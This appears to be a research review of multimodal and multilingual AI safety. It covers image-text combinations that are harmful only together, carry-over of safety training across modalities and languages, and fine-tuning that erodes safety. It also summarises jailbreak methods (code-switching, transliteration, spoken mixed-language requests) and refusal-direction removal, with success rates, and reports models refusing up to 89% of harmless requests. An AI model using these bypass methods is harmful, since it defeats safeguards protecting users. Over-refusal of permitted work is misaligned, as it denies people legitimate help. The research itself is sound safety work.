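For MiniCPM, a small open model, moving part of the request into a picture almost tripled the number of unsafe answers, from 10 to 29 out of 400. GPT-4o was equally safe with and without the picture, but it understood the text-only requests better. Some other open models were accidentally safe much more often. Salesforce's xGen-MM gave unsafe answers to 14% of the pairs and accidentally safe answers to 54%.

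In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison on more models. They had Gemini merge each picture and question into a single sentence with the same meaning. Twelve of the thirteen models behaved more safely with the merged sentence, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The exception, MiniCPM 4.5, was 4.7 points safer with the picture.

The text-only scores were also poor. On average, the thirteen models answered safely 51% of the time with the picture and 58% of the time when words replaced it. Replacing the picture closed only seven points of the 49-point gap to a perfect score, so most of the failures would have occurred in plain text.

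A merged sentence makes the task easier in two ways at once, because the model no longer has to read the picture or connect it to the question. Replacing the picture with a caption is a cleaner test of perception, since the caption and the question remain separate. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, did this with captions from a large vision-language model. They used SIUO, a set of 167 pairs of safe images and safe texts that are unsafe together. The share of safe answers changed as follows:

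| Model | With picture | With caption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| R1-Onevision | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| MM-Eureka | 28.1% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Kimi-VL | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 37.1% | 22.5% |

Lou and colleagues conclude from this and two other test sets that models recognise harmful intent better in text. The evidence from SIUO alone is weaker, since four models improved, three got worse, and the average hardly changed, from 28.6% to 28.1%. General captions may have hidden some real benefit, because they can omit the detail that makes a question dangerous.

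On a set of deliberate attacks, Llama's unsafe-response rate rose from 5.7% to 44.3% when captions replaced the pictures. Llama may refuse such requests partly because an image is present.

### Perception, knowledge and joining the parts

A model can miss a combined danger because it doesn't see the cliff in the photograph, doesn't know that the place is dangerous, or doesn't connect the danger with the question about running. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced SIUO, identifies three necessary abilities: integrating the two parts of the input, having the relevant knowledge, and reasoning about the answer's consequences. For 13 of the 15 models in that study, human reviewers rated fewer than half of the answers safe, but we can't tell from a low total score which ability was missing.

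#### Seen hazards that models still miss

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on perception. It uses 60 pairs of photographs that differ only in one small region. In one pair, a traffic light changes from green to red, and in another, the item on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. Three open models judged whether each photograph was safe when combined with the same request. In a separate query, each model answered a factual question about the changed region, such as whether the light was red.

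The models judged an unsafe photograph to be safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they had answered the factual question correctly:

| Model | Unsafe photographs judged safe | Hazard seen in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 24 | 19 |
| InternVL3 8B | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 12 |

A model that answered "yes" to every factual question would also seem to have seen every hazard. A stricter count includes only cases where the model answered correctly for both the safe and the unsafe photograph, and 54 of the 78 cases still qualify. Errors in perception therefore explain only a minority of these failures.

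But the factual question directs the model to the relevant detail. A model that can confirm a light is red when asked may not have picked out the light at all when someone asked about crossing. The study shows that the information was available to the model, which failed either to select it or to use it.

Gemma missed the fewest hazards, but it also classified 22 of the 60 safe photographs as unsafe. When given the unsafe photographs without a request, it classified 23 of them as unsafe, compared with four or five for the other two models. Some of its apparent success at combining picture and text may have been a reaction to the picture alone.

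Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also tested captions on 57 other pairs, in which one word of the request changed and the picture stayed the same. The three models judged 43, 39 and 28 of these correctly with the picture, and 42, 38 and 24 with a caption instead. As in the SIUO results, using a caption did not make the combination easier to judge.

#### Finding the detail that matters

The robot tasks of Zhou and colleagues separate the steps further. Before a robot turns on a microwave, the model controlling it has to realise that the contents matter, see that they include a knife and judge that this is dangerous. The researchers used a setup in which the model first names the important detail and then judges the task. They then supplied the correct information for one step at a time:

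| Information supplied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 69.0% |
| Which detail matters | 76.3% | 82.2% |
| What that detail looks like in the picture | 83.6% | 87.1% |

Knowing what to look for raised the models' share of correct judgements by 13 to 14 percentage points, and a correct description of it added another 5 to 7. The models still misjudged the remaining 13 to 16% of cases, even when they had the relevant fact.

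Some of those errors come from missing knowledge. Gemini, for example, failed to predict that dropping a phone on the floor would damage it. Missing knowledge may also explain much of the poor text-only performance that Liu and colleagues measured, because merging the picture's content into a sentence removes the need to see the picture but doesn't explain the danger. Better safety training on images and texts separately could fill these gaps without any examples that combine the two.

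#### Reasoning before the verdict

If models have the knowledge but don't use it, telling them to work through the parts should help. Palaskar and colleagues told five models to describe the image, summarise the text and consider the two together before choosing a label. F1 scores rose from 45.8% to 54.4% for GPT-4o and from 42.3% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The three stronger models changed by one percentage point or less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. The instruction may have added little for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it already reasons before it answers.

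Training a model to reason at length has even less consistent effects. Lou and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with the models they were built from. On SIUO, Kimi-VL-Thinking gave safe answers 10.9 percentage points more often than Kimi-VL, and in one example it noticed a risk that the original had ignored. But LLaVA-CoT gave safe answers 10.2 points less often than its original, and R1-Onevision 12.6 points less often. The other four changed by about three points or less. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to connect the parts of an input, but the training that produces it can weaken earlier safety training.

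### Models from late 2025 and 2026

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came closest to being both safe and helpful. It responded safely to 66.6% of the dangerous pairs and helpfully to 93.4% of the harmless pairs that looked suspicious. The small open model Qwen3-VL 8B was slightly safer, at 70.3%, but helped with only 63.1% of the harmless pairs, so part of its safety probably comes from refusing pairs that look suspicious. Ovis2.5 9B helped with 90.0% of the harmless pairs but responded safely to only 36.2% of the dangerous ones.

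Gemini 3 Pro also did much better at noticing hazards than at withholding harmful help. It responded safely to 82.9% of pairs where an innocent-looking request hid a risk, but to only 40.5% of pairs where a useful answer would help someone do harm. A single safety score for images would hide this difference.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests newer models on several images that are harmless separately and toxic as a set. Its images come from splitting the description of an unsafe scene into parts that are each safe. When the images in a set appeared side by side, the models gave these results:

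| Model | Unsafe sets flagged | Safe sets flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% |

Models can therefore miss harm that arises from combining harmless parts even when all the parts are in the same modality. Greater general ability doesn't seem to remove this problem, since InternVL3, a small open model, caught more unsafe sets than GPT-5.4 and made fewer mistakes on safe ones. These results come from a labelling task and predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they give only a rough idea of how today's best models would answer users.

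### Two mixtures in one input

A Hindi question about a photograph combines a change of language with a change of modality. Röttger and colleagues translated their 400 texts into ten languages, kept the pictures the same, and tested GPT-4o and MiniCPM on the 200 "Should I …?" questions in each language. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in any language. MiniCPM gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the questions in English, 36.5% in Hindi and an average of 4.7% across the other nine languages.

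The Hindi figure may reflect a quirk of MiniCPM more than a general effect of mixing inputs, because the model began its Hindi answers with "yes" unusually often. Across the ten languages, almost half of its answers were safe only by accident, compared with 5% in English. The test had no text-only versions in these languages, so it can't show whether the picture and the language together caused more harm than each would separately.

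Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, combined speech with code-switching. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then produced versions that mixed each possible pair of languages, and a speech synthesiser read everything aloud. Nine models that accept sound responded to the recordings. A judge model classified each response to a harmful request as a refusal, an off-topic answer or a harmful answer:

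| Spoken request | Refusals | Off-topic answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference on average. The rise in the last row is larger partly because the single-language average includes English, usually the safest language, while the last row contains no English. Even if the models had given no harmful answers in English, the other four languages would average 16.4 × 5/4 = 20.5%. Mixing two of them therefore added at least 0.4 percentage points, and at most 4.5 if English was no safer than the rest. As with written prompts, much of the apparent effect of mixing may come from the languages themselves.

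Poor comprehension doesn't explain the rise in harmful answers. The share of harmless requests that the models answered properly fell from 70.9% for requests in one language to 55.7% for requests that mixed two languages other than English. If the models had only understood less, harmful answers should have become rarer too. Mistral's Voxtral gave harmful answers to almost half of the harmful requests in those mixtures, yet it handled 68.5% of the harmless ones correctly.

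By contrast, the SALMoNN model's rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% in one language to 10.7% in two languages other than English. This fall is not good evidence of safety, because the model could barely transcribe speech and refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried a remedy suggested by theory, turning the mixed input into a pure one before responding. They instructed each model to restate an unclear request in English and check its intent. Averaged over all the language conditions, Voxtral's harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 21.8%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 7.2% to 69.0%. For GPT-4o, harmful answers fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 89.3%. The harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones, so this is a severe test of over-refusal. Because the instruction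 combined restating with checking, the experiment can't show whether restating alone would have made the models so cautious.

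## Controlled experiments: train on some kinds of input, test on others

Controlled experiments avoid the main weakness of tests on finished models, because the researchers choose the safety data themselves and know which kinds of input it leaves out.

### Transfer experiments and composition experiments

In this section, A and B are two kinds of input, and A+B is their mixture. In a transfer experiment, researchers give a model safety training on A and test it on B or A+B. In a composition experiment, they give it safety training on both A and B, in separate examples, and test it on A+B.

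Only a composition experiment, which trains a model on each kind of input separately and then tests it on mixtures, can show whether safe behaviour on the parts carries over to the whole. Suppose a model learns to refuse harmful requests in English and then complies with one that is half German. It may be unable to handle the combination, or it may never have learned to refuse in German. Adding refusals in pure German to the training data rules out the second explanation.

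The result also needs something to compare it with. In this invented example, researchers train copies of one model on the same requests in different forms:

| Safety training added | Harmful answers to half-English, half-German requests |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| English | 25% |
| English and German, in separate examples | 10% |
| Mixed sentences | 5% |

Training on mixed sentences lowers the rate by 35 points. Training on the two languages separately lowers it by 30 points, which is 30/35 = 86% of the reduction from matching data. This fraction, the carry-over share, is also useful for transfer experiments. Training on English alone lowers the rate by 15 points, a share of 15/35 = 43%. The comparison is fair only if the training sets contain the same requests in the same numbers, and few real experiments meet that condition.

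Eight studies from 2024 to 2026 come closest to training on some kinds of input and testing on others. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) and *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examine whether safety training in text protects models that also read images. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds sound. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on threatening pictures, and *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) studies models that generate images. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares languages. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) study fine-tuning that damages safety.

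| Study | Training data | Test inputs | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Text, or image and text | Text; image and text | A → A+B |
| Hu and colleagues | Text, or image and text | Image and text | A → A+B |
| Pan and colleagues | Text, or image and text | Text alone and with image, audio or both | A → A+B |
| Yang and colleagues | Text, image and text, or both sets | Image and text | A → A+B |
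| Aerni and colleagues | Refusals of a common word | A rare wording | A → B |
| Miao and colleagues | English, or several languages | One language at a time | A → B |
| Roh and colleagues | Speech, or its transcript | Speech | A → B |
| Gulati and Raval | Image and text | Image and text; text | A+B → A |

The eight experiments show how far safety training, or damage to it, spreads from one kind of input to another. None is a composition experiment on safety, so the main question has to be answered indirectly from these results. Most of the models had already had some safety training, so a kind of input missing from the new data may not be new to the model.

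### Safety data in text and images, tests with sound

Pan and colleagues started from 972 harmful requests and made 24 versions of each. In most versions, the harmful phrase is in a picture, video or recording instead of the text, which only refers to it. When a version has both sound and pictures, both contain the phrase. The underlying request is the same in all 24 versions, so the benchmark tests the effect of changing its form and doesn't cover inputs that are harmful only in combination.

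To avoid counting a model as safe when it had only misunderstood an input, they asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it perceived, and excluded the inputs it had misunderstood. Among the inputs that Gemini 3 Pro understood, it gave harmful answers to 6.8% of those in one modality, 19.8% of those in two, and 27.5% of those that combined text and sound with a picture or video. The rate for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%.

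For the training experiment, they took MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model that accepts all these modalities, and gave separate copies safety training on four existing datasets. Two contain only text and two contain images with text. None contains sound. The unsafe-response rates, again among inputs the model understood, were:

| Safety data | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text |
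|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Pan and colleagues describe a "diagonal effect", in which each dataset helps most on the modality it contains. Their measure combines the unsafe-response rate u with the refusal rate r:

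score = (1 − u) · (1 + 0.5r) / 1.5

They then divide the improvement in the score by the largest improvement possible:

gap recovered = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

HH-Harmless raised the score for text from 0.75 to 0.87, which closed 48% of the gap to 1. It raised the score for image and text from 0.29 to 0.47, which closed 25% of the gap.

The pattern for text data depends on this choice of measure. In percentage points, training on HH-Harmless lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 10 points on text and by 21 to 23 points on each of the other three kinds of input. Text training did carry over, but unsafe rates on those other inputs started much higher and remained far above the rate for text. On image-text requests, the two text datasets achieved 24% to 47% of the reduction that the image-text datasets did.

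Carry-over in the other direction was stronger. The image-text datasets made the model as safe on text as the best text dataset did. They also reduced harmful answers to spoken requests more than either text dataset did, although they contain no speech. This may be because they teach a model to refuse when the harmful content is outside the typed words. But the datasets also differ in their requests and training methods, which could also explain the result.

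#### The same data in four forms

A second experiment removes much of that confound. Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard each into four forms: text, image and text, audio and text, and all three together. They trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o on each of the eight datasets and tested each copy on the form it was trained on. These copies scored only slightly higher than copies trained on the same dataset in its original form.

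Matching data added only a small gain, so by this comparison most of the available benefit had already carried over from the original form. If missing coverage were the main problem, matching data should have helped a lot. The small gain also weakens the conclusion Pan and colleagues draw from the first experiment, that training on one set of modalities is "highly susceptible to out-of-distribution problems".

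Even when trained on matching data, the model improved least on inputs that combined image, audio and text. Pan and colleagues infer that such inputs are inherently harder, so the same number of examples helps less. A developer may therefore need more training data for complex mixtures than for simple ones. The evidence comes from a single small model. The experiment also can't show whether the trained copies became too cautious, because all the test requests are harmful and the score rewards refusals.

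The researchers could have used the same eight datasets to test composition. They could have trained one copy of the model on both the image-text and audio-text versions, tested it on inputs that combine image, audio and text, and compared it with the copy trained on such inputs. But because the picture and the recording repeat the same harmful phrase, a good result would have shown only that safety training carries over to changes of form.

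### When text-only training seemed to be enough

Two years earlier, Chakraborty and colleagues had reached a much more optimistic conclusion about text. They reasoned that because a typical vision-language model converts images into the same internal format as words before its language model processes them, changing the language model alone might make it safe for any form of input.

Their method, unlearning, trains a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. It minimises

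L = −0.5 · L(harmful requests, harmful answers) + L(harmful requests, refusals) + D

Because of the minus sign, training makes the harmful answers less probable. D is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and the changed model on harmless prompts, and it keeps ordinary answers close to what they were. They applied this to two LLaVA models, using either text alone or images with text, and also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on images with text. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the unsafe-response rates on two sets of image-text attacks were:

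| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, image and text (FigStep) | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning, image and text (FigStep) | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning, image and text (JailbreakV) | 7.9% | 6.8% |

In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, text-only unlearning worked much better than image-text unlearning and took 2.2 hours of training instead of 14.7. But the image-text version used FigStep, a small dataset whose images all show written words. When the researchers fine-tuned on the broader JailbreakV collection, images with text worked almost as well as text alone. They attribute the weak image-text result to FigStep's narrow coverage and conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than its modality. Their experiment supports that conclusion better than it supports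 the claim that images add nothing, because no two training sets contain the same requests with and without images.

Hu and colleagues later reran text-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the resulting model repeated itself. It responded safely to at least 90% of the harmful requests in each of their tests but scored zero on two tests of general ability. The rerun may be at fault, because the model in the original experiment kept its accuracy on questions about images (68.5%, compared with 68.2% before unlearning). Ordinary fine-tuning on text avoided these problems and roughly matched image-text training on the usual safety benchmarks.

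#### Harm that the text already revealed

Hu and colleagues examined the benchmarks to explain this match. If a photograph of a casino comes with a request about setting up an illegal gambling site, a model can refuse based on the text alone. The text is a single-modality shortcut, a cue in one modality that lets a model pass a test meant to require two.

A guard model classified each image-text pair and then its text alone. In JailbreakV, it flagged 65.4% of the pairs, and for 65.0% of all pairs it flagged both the pair and the text alone. The gap between these two figures was below one percentage point in all four benchmarks examined. A guard model that ignored images would produce the same result, so this check is weak without evidence that the guard model uses them.

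A new benchmark provides a better check. VLSBench has 2,241 unsafe pairs in which the text is harmless by itself, such as a question about getting "fast results" from the equipment in a picture. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on safety data in text or in images with text. GPT-4o counted an answer as safe if it refused or gave a suitable warning:

| Model | Safe answers before | After text training | After image-text training | Carry-over share |
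|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% | 83% |

The last column divides the gain from text training by the gain from image-text training. The results partly support the explanation. Text training nearly matched image-text training on the old benchmarks but fell behind when the text no longer revealed the harm, so the shortcut had made text training look more effective than it was.

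It doesn't account for Qwen2-VL, though. Training on text alone raised its share of safe answers by almost 54 points on pairs whose text is harmless. Perhaps the model already represented the meaning of a picture and a sentence together, and text training taught it to refuse or warn whenever the combined meaning was harmful. If so, the training really did carry over to mixed inputs, which theory allows for models with suitable representations.

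Text training may also have made Qwen2-VL more cautious about everything. VLSBench has no safe pairs, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text training, which hints at a wider change. It fell further, to 30.3, after image-text training, so the extra safety from images may also be partly caution. Repeating VLSBench with a harmless counterpart for each unsafe pair would settle this.

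The LLaVA results show how much the starting model matters. Even with the most effective method, reinforcement learning with image-text preference data, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave safe answers only 35.5% of the time. A weak model may be unable to connect a picture with a question, in which case no kind of safety data can help much.

### Threatening pictures without refusals

Yang and colleagues included no refusals in their main training set. They had GPT-4o-mini turn summaries of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, and generated 700 pictures from these. They then fine-tuned models on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about the pictures, such as what a scene shows or what a place is for. They hypothesized that repeated exposure to such scenes would make a model more vigilant.

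The average unsafe-response rate across three sets of image-text attacks fell from 38.8% to 14.2% for Qwen3-VL 8B, and from 68.7% to 23.8% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. These reductions were slightly larger than those from fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset with explicit refusals. The models refused only 2–3% of ordinary questions, compared with 9–13% after training on VLGuard.

Yang and colleagues then compared three training sets: the pictures with neutral questions, safety data in text, and both together. Training on only the pictures with neutral questions gave the lowest unsafe-response rates on all four models, 4 to 7 percentage points below the combined set. They conclude from this that safety training in one modality does not transfer to another.

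The comparison can't support such a broad claim because the sets differ in content as well as modality. One contains neutral descriptions of threatening scenes, and the other explicit refusals. A fair test would present the same content in pictures and in words. Their proposed mechanism is that text training changes only the language model and leaves the visual pathway unchanged, but their picture training also froze the image encoder and updated only the language model.

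The combined set contains harmful requests in text and harmless questions with images, while the test uses harmful requests with images. This resembles the missing-group case from the theory of additive energies. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on the combined set were less safe than models trained on the image data alone.

### A wording that refusal training missed

Safety training can also fail to affect what a model learned in another modality. Aerni and colleagues showed this with Janus-Pro, an open model that takes text and generates images, using pictures of feet as a stand-in for unsafe content. They first trained the model to draw feet when a prompt contained a rare expression for them. They then trained it in text to refuse requests that named feet in ordinary or misspelled words, and to accept requests for other pictures.

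The model refused 89% of the requests with the ordinary word and 24% of those with the rare expression. It never refused the harmless requests, so its refusals of the rare expression show that some of the training carried over. These percentages are averages of three training runs whose results varied a lot, but the rare expression led to fewer refusals in every run.

Both versions of the request are plain text, so this tests transfer between two wordings, not transfer to mixed inputs. It matters here because of the cause that Aerni and colleagues propose. They argue that a model can learn to draw what a phrase refers to without being able to explain the phrase in words. A refusal learned in words would then not be triggered, even though the model can draw the picture.

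Their other experiments support this. They gave invented names to shapes, positions, colours and background patterns, and trained two models to draw 80% of the 840 possible combinations. Both models also drew most of the remaining combinations correctly. But on multiple-choice questions about what the names meant, the models often scored close to chance. Janus-Pro identified shapes 23% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

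This is the only test of new combinations in the eight studies, and it measures drawing ability, not safety. It shows how the gap Wei and colleagues describe could arise for combinations. Drawing ability carried over to new combinations, but the verbal knowledge a text-based refusal would need was mostly missing even for the individual parts.

### Other languages and encodings

Safety training seems to transfer between languages more easily than between modalities, at least in some models. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful requests with safe replies, either in English alone or in English and several other languages. They updated only a small set of parameters, under 1% of the total, that they had linked to refusal. Average unsafe-response rates for Gemma 2 9B on two multilingual tests were:

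| Safety data | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| English | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| English and other languages | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Training in English alone achieved 73% of the full reduction on the first test and 84% on the second. Qwen3 8B benefited much more from the other languages. Its unsafe-response rate on MultiJail was 23.4% after training in English and 8.3% after training in several languages. How much the English data helped Qwen is unclear, because the study's tables disagree about which test was harder for the model before training.

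Miao and colleagues also left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and tested the model on that language. Averaged over five languages, the unsafe-response rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In Nepali it fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, but in Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%. Safety training in some languages can therefore make a model much safer in another, but the size of the improvement varies by language.

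Every prompt in these tests is in a single language. One version of Gemma was trained on several languages, but never mixed, and testing it on bilingual sentences would have shown whether its safety training carries over to mixed inputs. The same test could be run on a model trained on the dataset of Krasnodębska and colleagues.

In 2024, OpenAI reported that a method called deliberative alignment improved generalization beyond the training data. The method trains a model to recall written safety policies and reason about them before answering. OpenAI's tests included conversations in languages other than English and in encoded text. An explicit policy may help because it describes the harm regardless of the request's form. But the test requests are pure inputs, so these results also concern transfer from one kind of input to another, not to mixed inputs.

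### Damage that spreads unevenly

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety, and comparing the damage across modalities is another way to see how closely a model's behaviour in one is tied to its behaviour in another. If refusal worked the same way on every input, fine-tuning that weakens it through one modality should weaken it equally in all of them.

Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on about 1,500 photographs of faces with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, some about everyday photographs and some in text only. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or prejudiced content, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. They varied the rank of the fine-tuning, a setting that limits how much training can change the model:

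| Rank | Questions with photographs | Questions in text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.4 on the questions with photographs. After light fine-tuning, a developer who tested only text would have found almost nothing wrong. Stronger fine-tuning worsened the results on both text and photographs, so the two modalities are only partly separate.

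The difference between the columns may overstate the effect of modality. The text test has 150 general prompts about knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and the other test has 250 questions about photographs. A photograph of people may give the model more chances to repeat the stereotypes it learned. Asking the same questions once with a picture and once with a written description would separate the effect of modality from the effect of content.

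#### Harmless speech and its transcript

Roh and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They fine-tuned models that accept speech on ordinary spoken questions and answers, with no harmful content. In one experiment, they used either the recordings or transcripts of the same recordings, and kept the number of training steps the same. They chose the quarter of the data whose wording was closest to that of harmful requests, and then tested the models on harmful requests read aloud:

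| Model | Before | After training on transcripts | After training on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |

Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on harmless text made it safer on spoken requests, but fine-tuning it on the same content as speech made it less safe. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe in both cases, and more so with text. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model converts sound for its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses sound heavily, which may keep speech further from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes sound through with little change, so fine-tuning on text can more easily disturb how the model handles speech.

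That explanation remains a conjecture, because the comparison covers only two models. The size of the effects is also uncertain, because small changes in the training data could change the results a lot. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned a third model, Kimi-Audio, on random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of one dataset, its unsafe-response rates were 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7%. With variation this large, the seven-point difference between text and speech on Qwen2.5-Omni could be chance. The opposite changes on Audio Flamingo 3 are stronger evidence, since training on transcripts lowered its rate on this test at every amount of data they tried.

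## Measurements inside the model: is the harm missed, or noticed and not acted on?

When a model complies with a harmful mixed request, its activations can help show whether it missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. The distinction matters because a model that misses the harm needs better representations of unfamiliar inputs, while one that detects it needs training that ties refusal to the harm signal.

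Some studies only read the activations, while others also alter them to test what causes a refusal.

### Probes and the refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents each position in the text as a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a score from this list:

score = w · h + b

The researcher trains w and b on labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

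The refusal direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length 1:

r = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The projection r̂ · h measures how strongly the direction is present in an activation. Researchers can remove the direction or add more of it:

removal: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

addition: h′ = h + α r̂

The difference r also reflects any other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics. Researchers therefore compute r at many layers and keep the version whose removal reduces refusals most.

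### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, applied this method to prompts in English and 13 other languages. They computed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English prompts, then removed it while models answered 572 harmful prompts in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance, to about 90% or more in nearly every language on three models. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

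These are interventions, so they show that the direction affects refusal in all these languages. The direction is a good candidate for the small part of the representation that the theoretical bound on carry-over requires.

If the same direction controls refusal in all of these languages, why are models so much less safe in some of them? Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

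Wang and colleagues attribute this to how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in each language. In an invented example, a model declines whenever the projection exceeds 5. Harmless prompts average 2 in both English and Korean. Harmful prompts average 8 in English but only 5 in Korean. The direction is the same in both languages, yet about half of the harmful Korean prompts fall below the threshold, so the model doesn't decline them.

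Their evidence for this is mixed. They used the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tighter and better separated clusters. For Llama, it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, the clusters were least separated in German, but Llama complied with only 3.5% of the harmful German prompts.

An intervention provides stronger evidence for the explanation. Wang and colleagues computed the average difference between harmful prompts that the model had answered and those it had refused. When they added this difference to the refused prompts, the model answered 20–70% of them. When they subtracted it from the answered prompts, the model refused nearly all of them.

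### Minionese: four ways of altering a prompt

Every prompt in that study is in a single language, but *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) includes code-switching. The researchers paired 385 harmful English prompts with harmless ones of similar structure and length, then altered each prompt in four ways in each of 18 languages, producing 55,440 prompts. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4.

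Three small open models answered the prompts: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The results column gives the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse.

| Alteration | Method | Examples of results |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | Translate the whole prompt | Llama: about 8% on average in Tier 1, 97% in Zulu, 100% in Yoruba |
| Code-switching | Translate only the words that make the prompt harmful | Llama: 46% in Guaraní, 82% in Yoruba, 85% in Zulu |
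| Transliteration | Translate, then write in another script | Llama: 97% in Chinese, 99% in Korean |
| Translationese | Translate, translate back, then translate again | Aya: 51% in Korean, against 14% with full translation |

Code-switching succeeded in every tier, and its success rate varied less by language than that of full translation. But on Llama, it succeeded less often than full translation in Yoruba and Zulu. This fits the earlier finding that the main risk comes from moving the harmful content out of English, whatever language surrounds it.

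The models mostly refused in far fewer combinations of language and alteration in Tier 3 than in Tier 2. The share fell from 75% to 31% for both Llama and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen.

The rates probably overstate the danger because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. They excluded incoherent answers, but their filter checked only language, characters and length. If a model misread romanised Korean and discussed something harmless, its answer would still count as a success.

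The Yoruba result on Qwen also looks like an artefact. The rate fell from 75% with full translation to 0% with transliteration, but Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should change little apart from accents and similar marks.

#### Harm not represented, and harm represented too weakly

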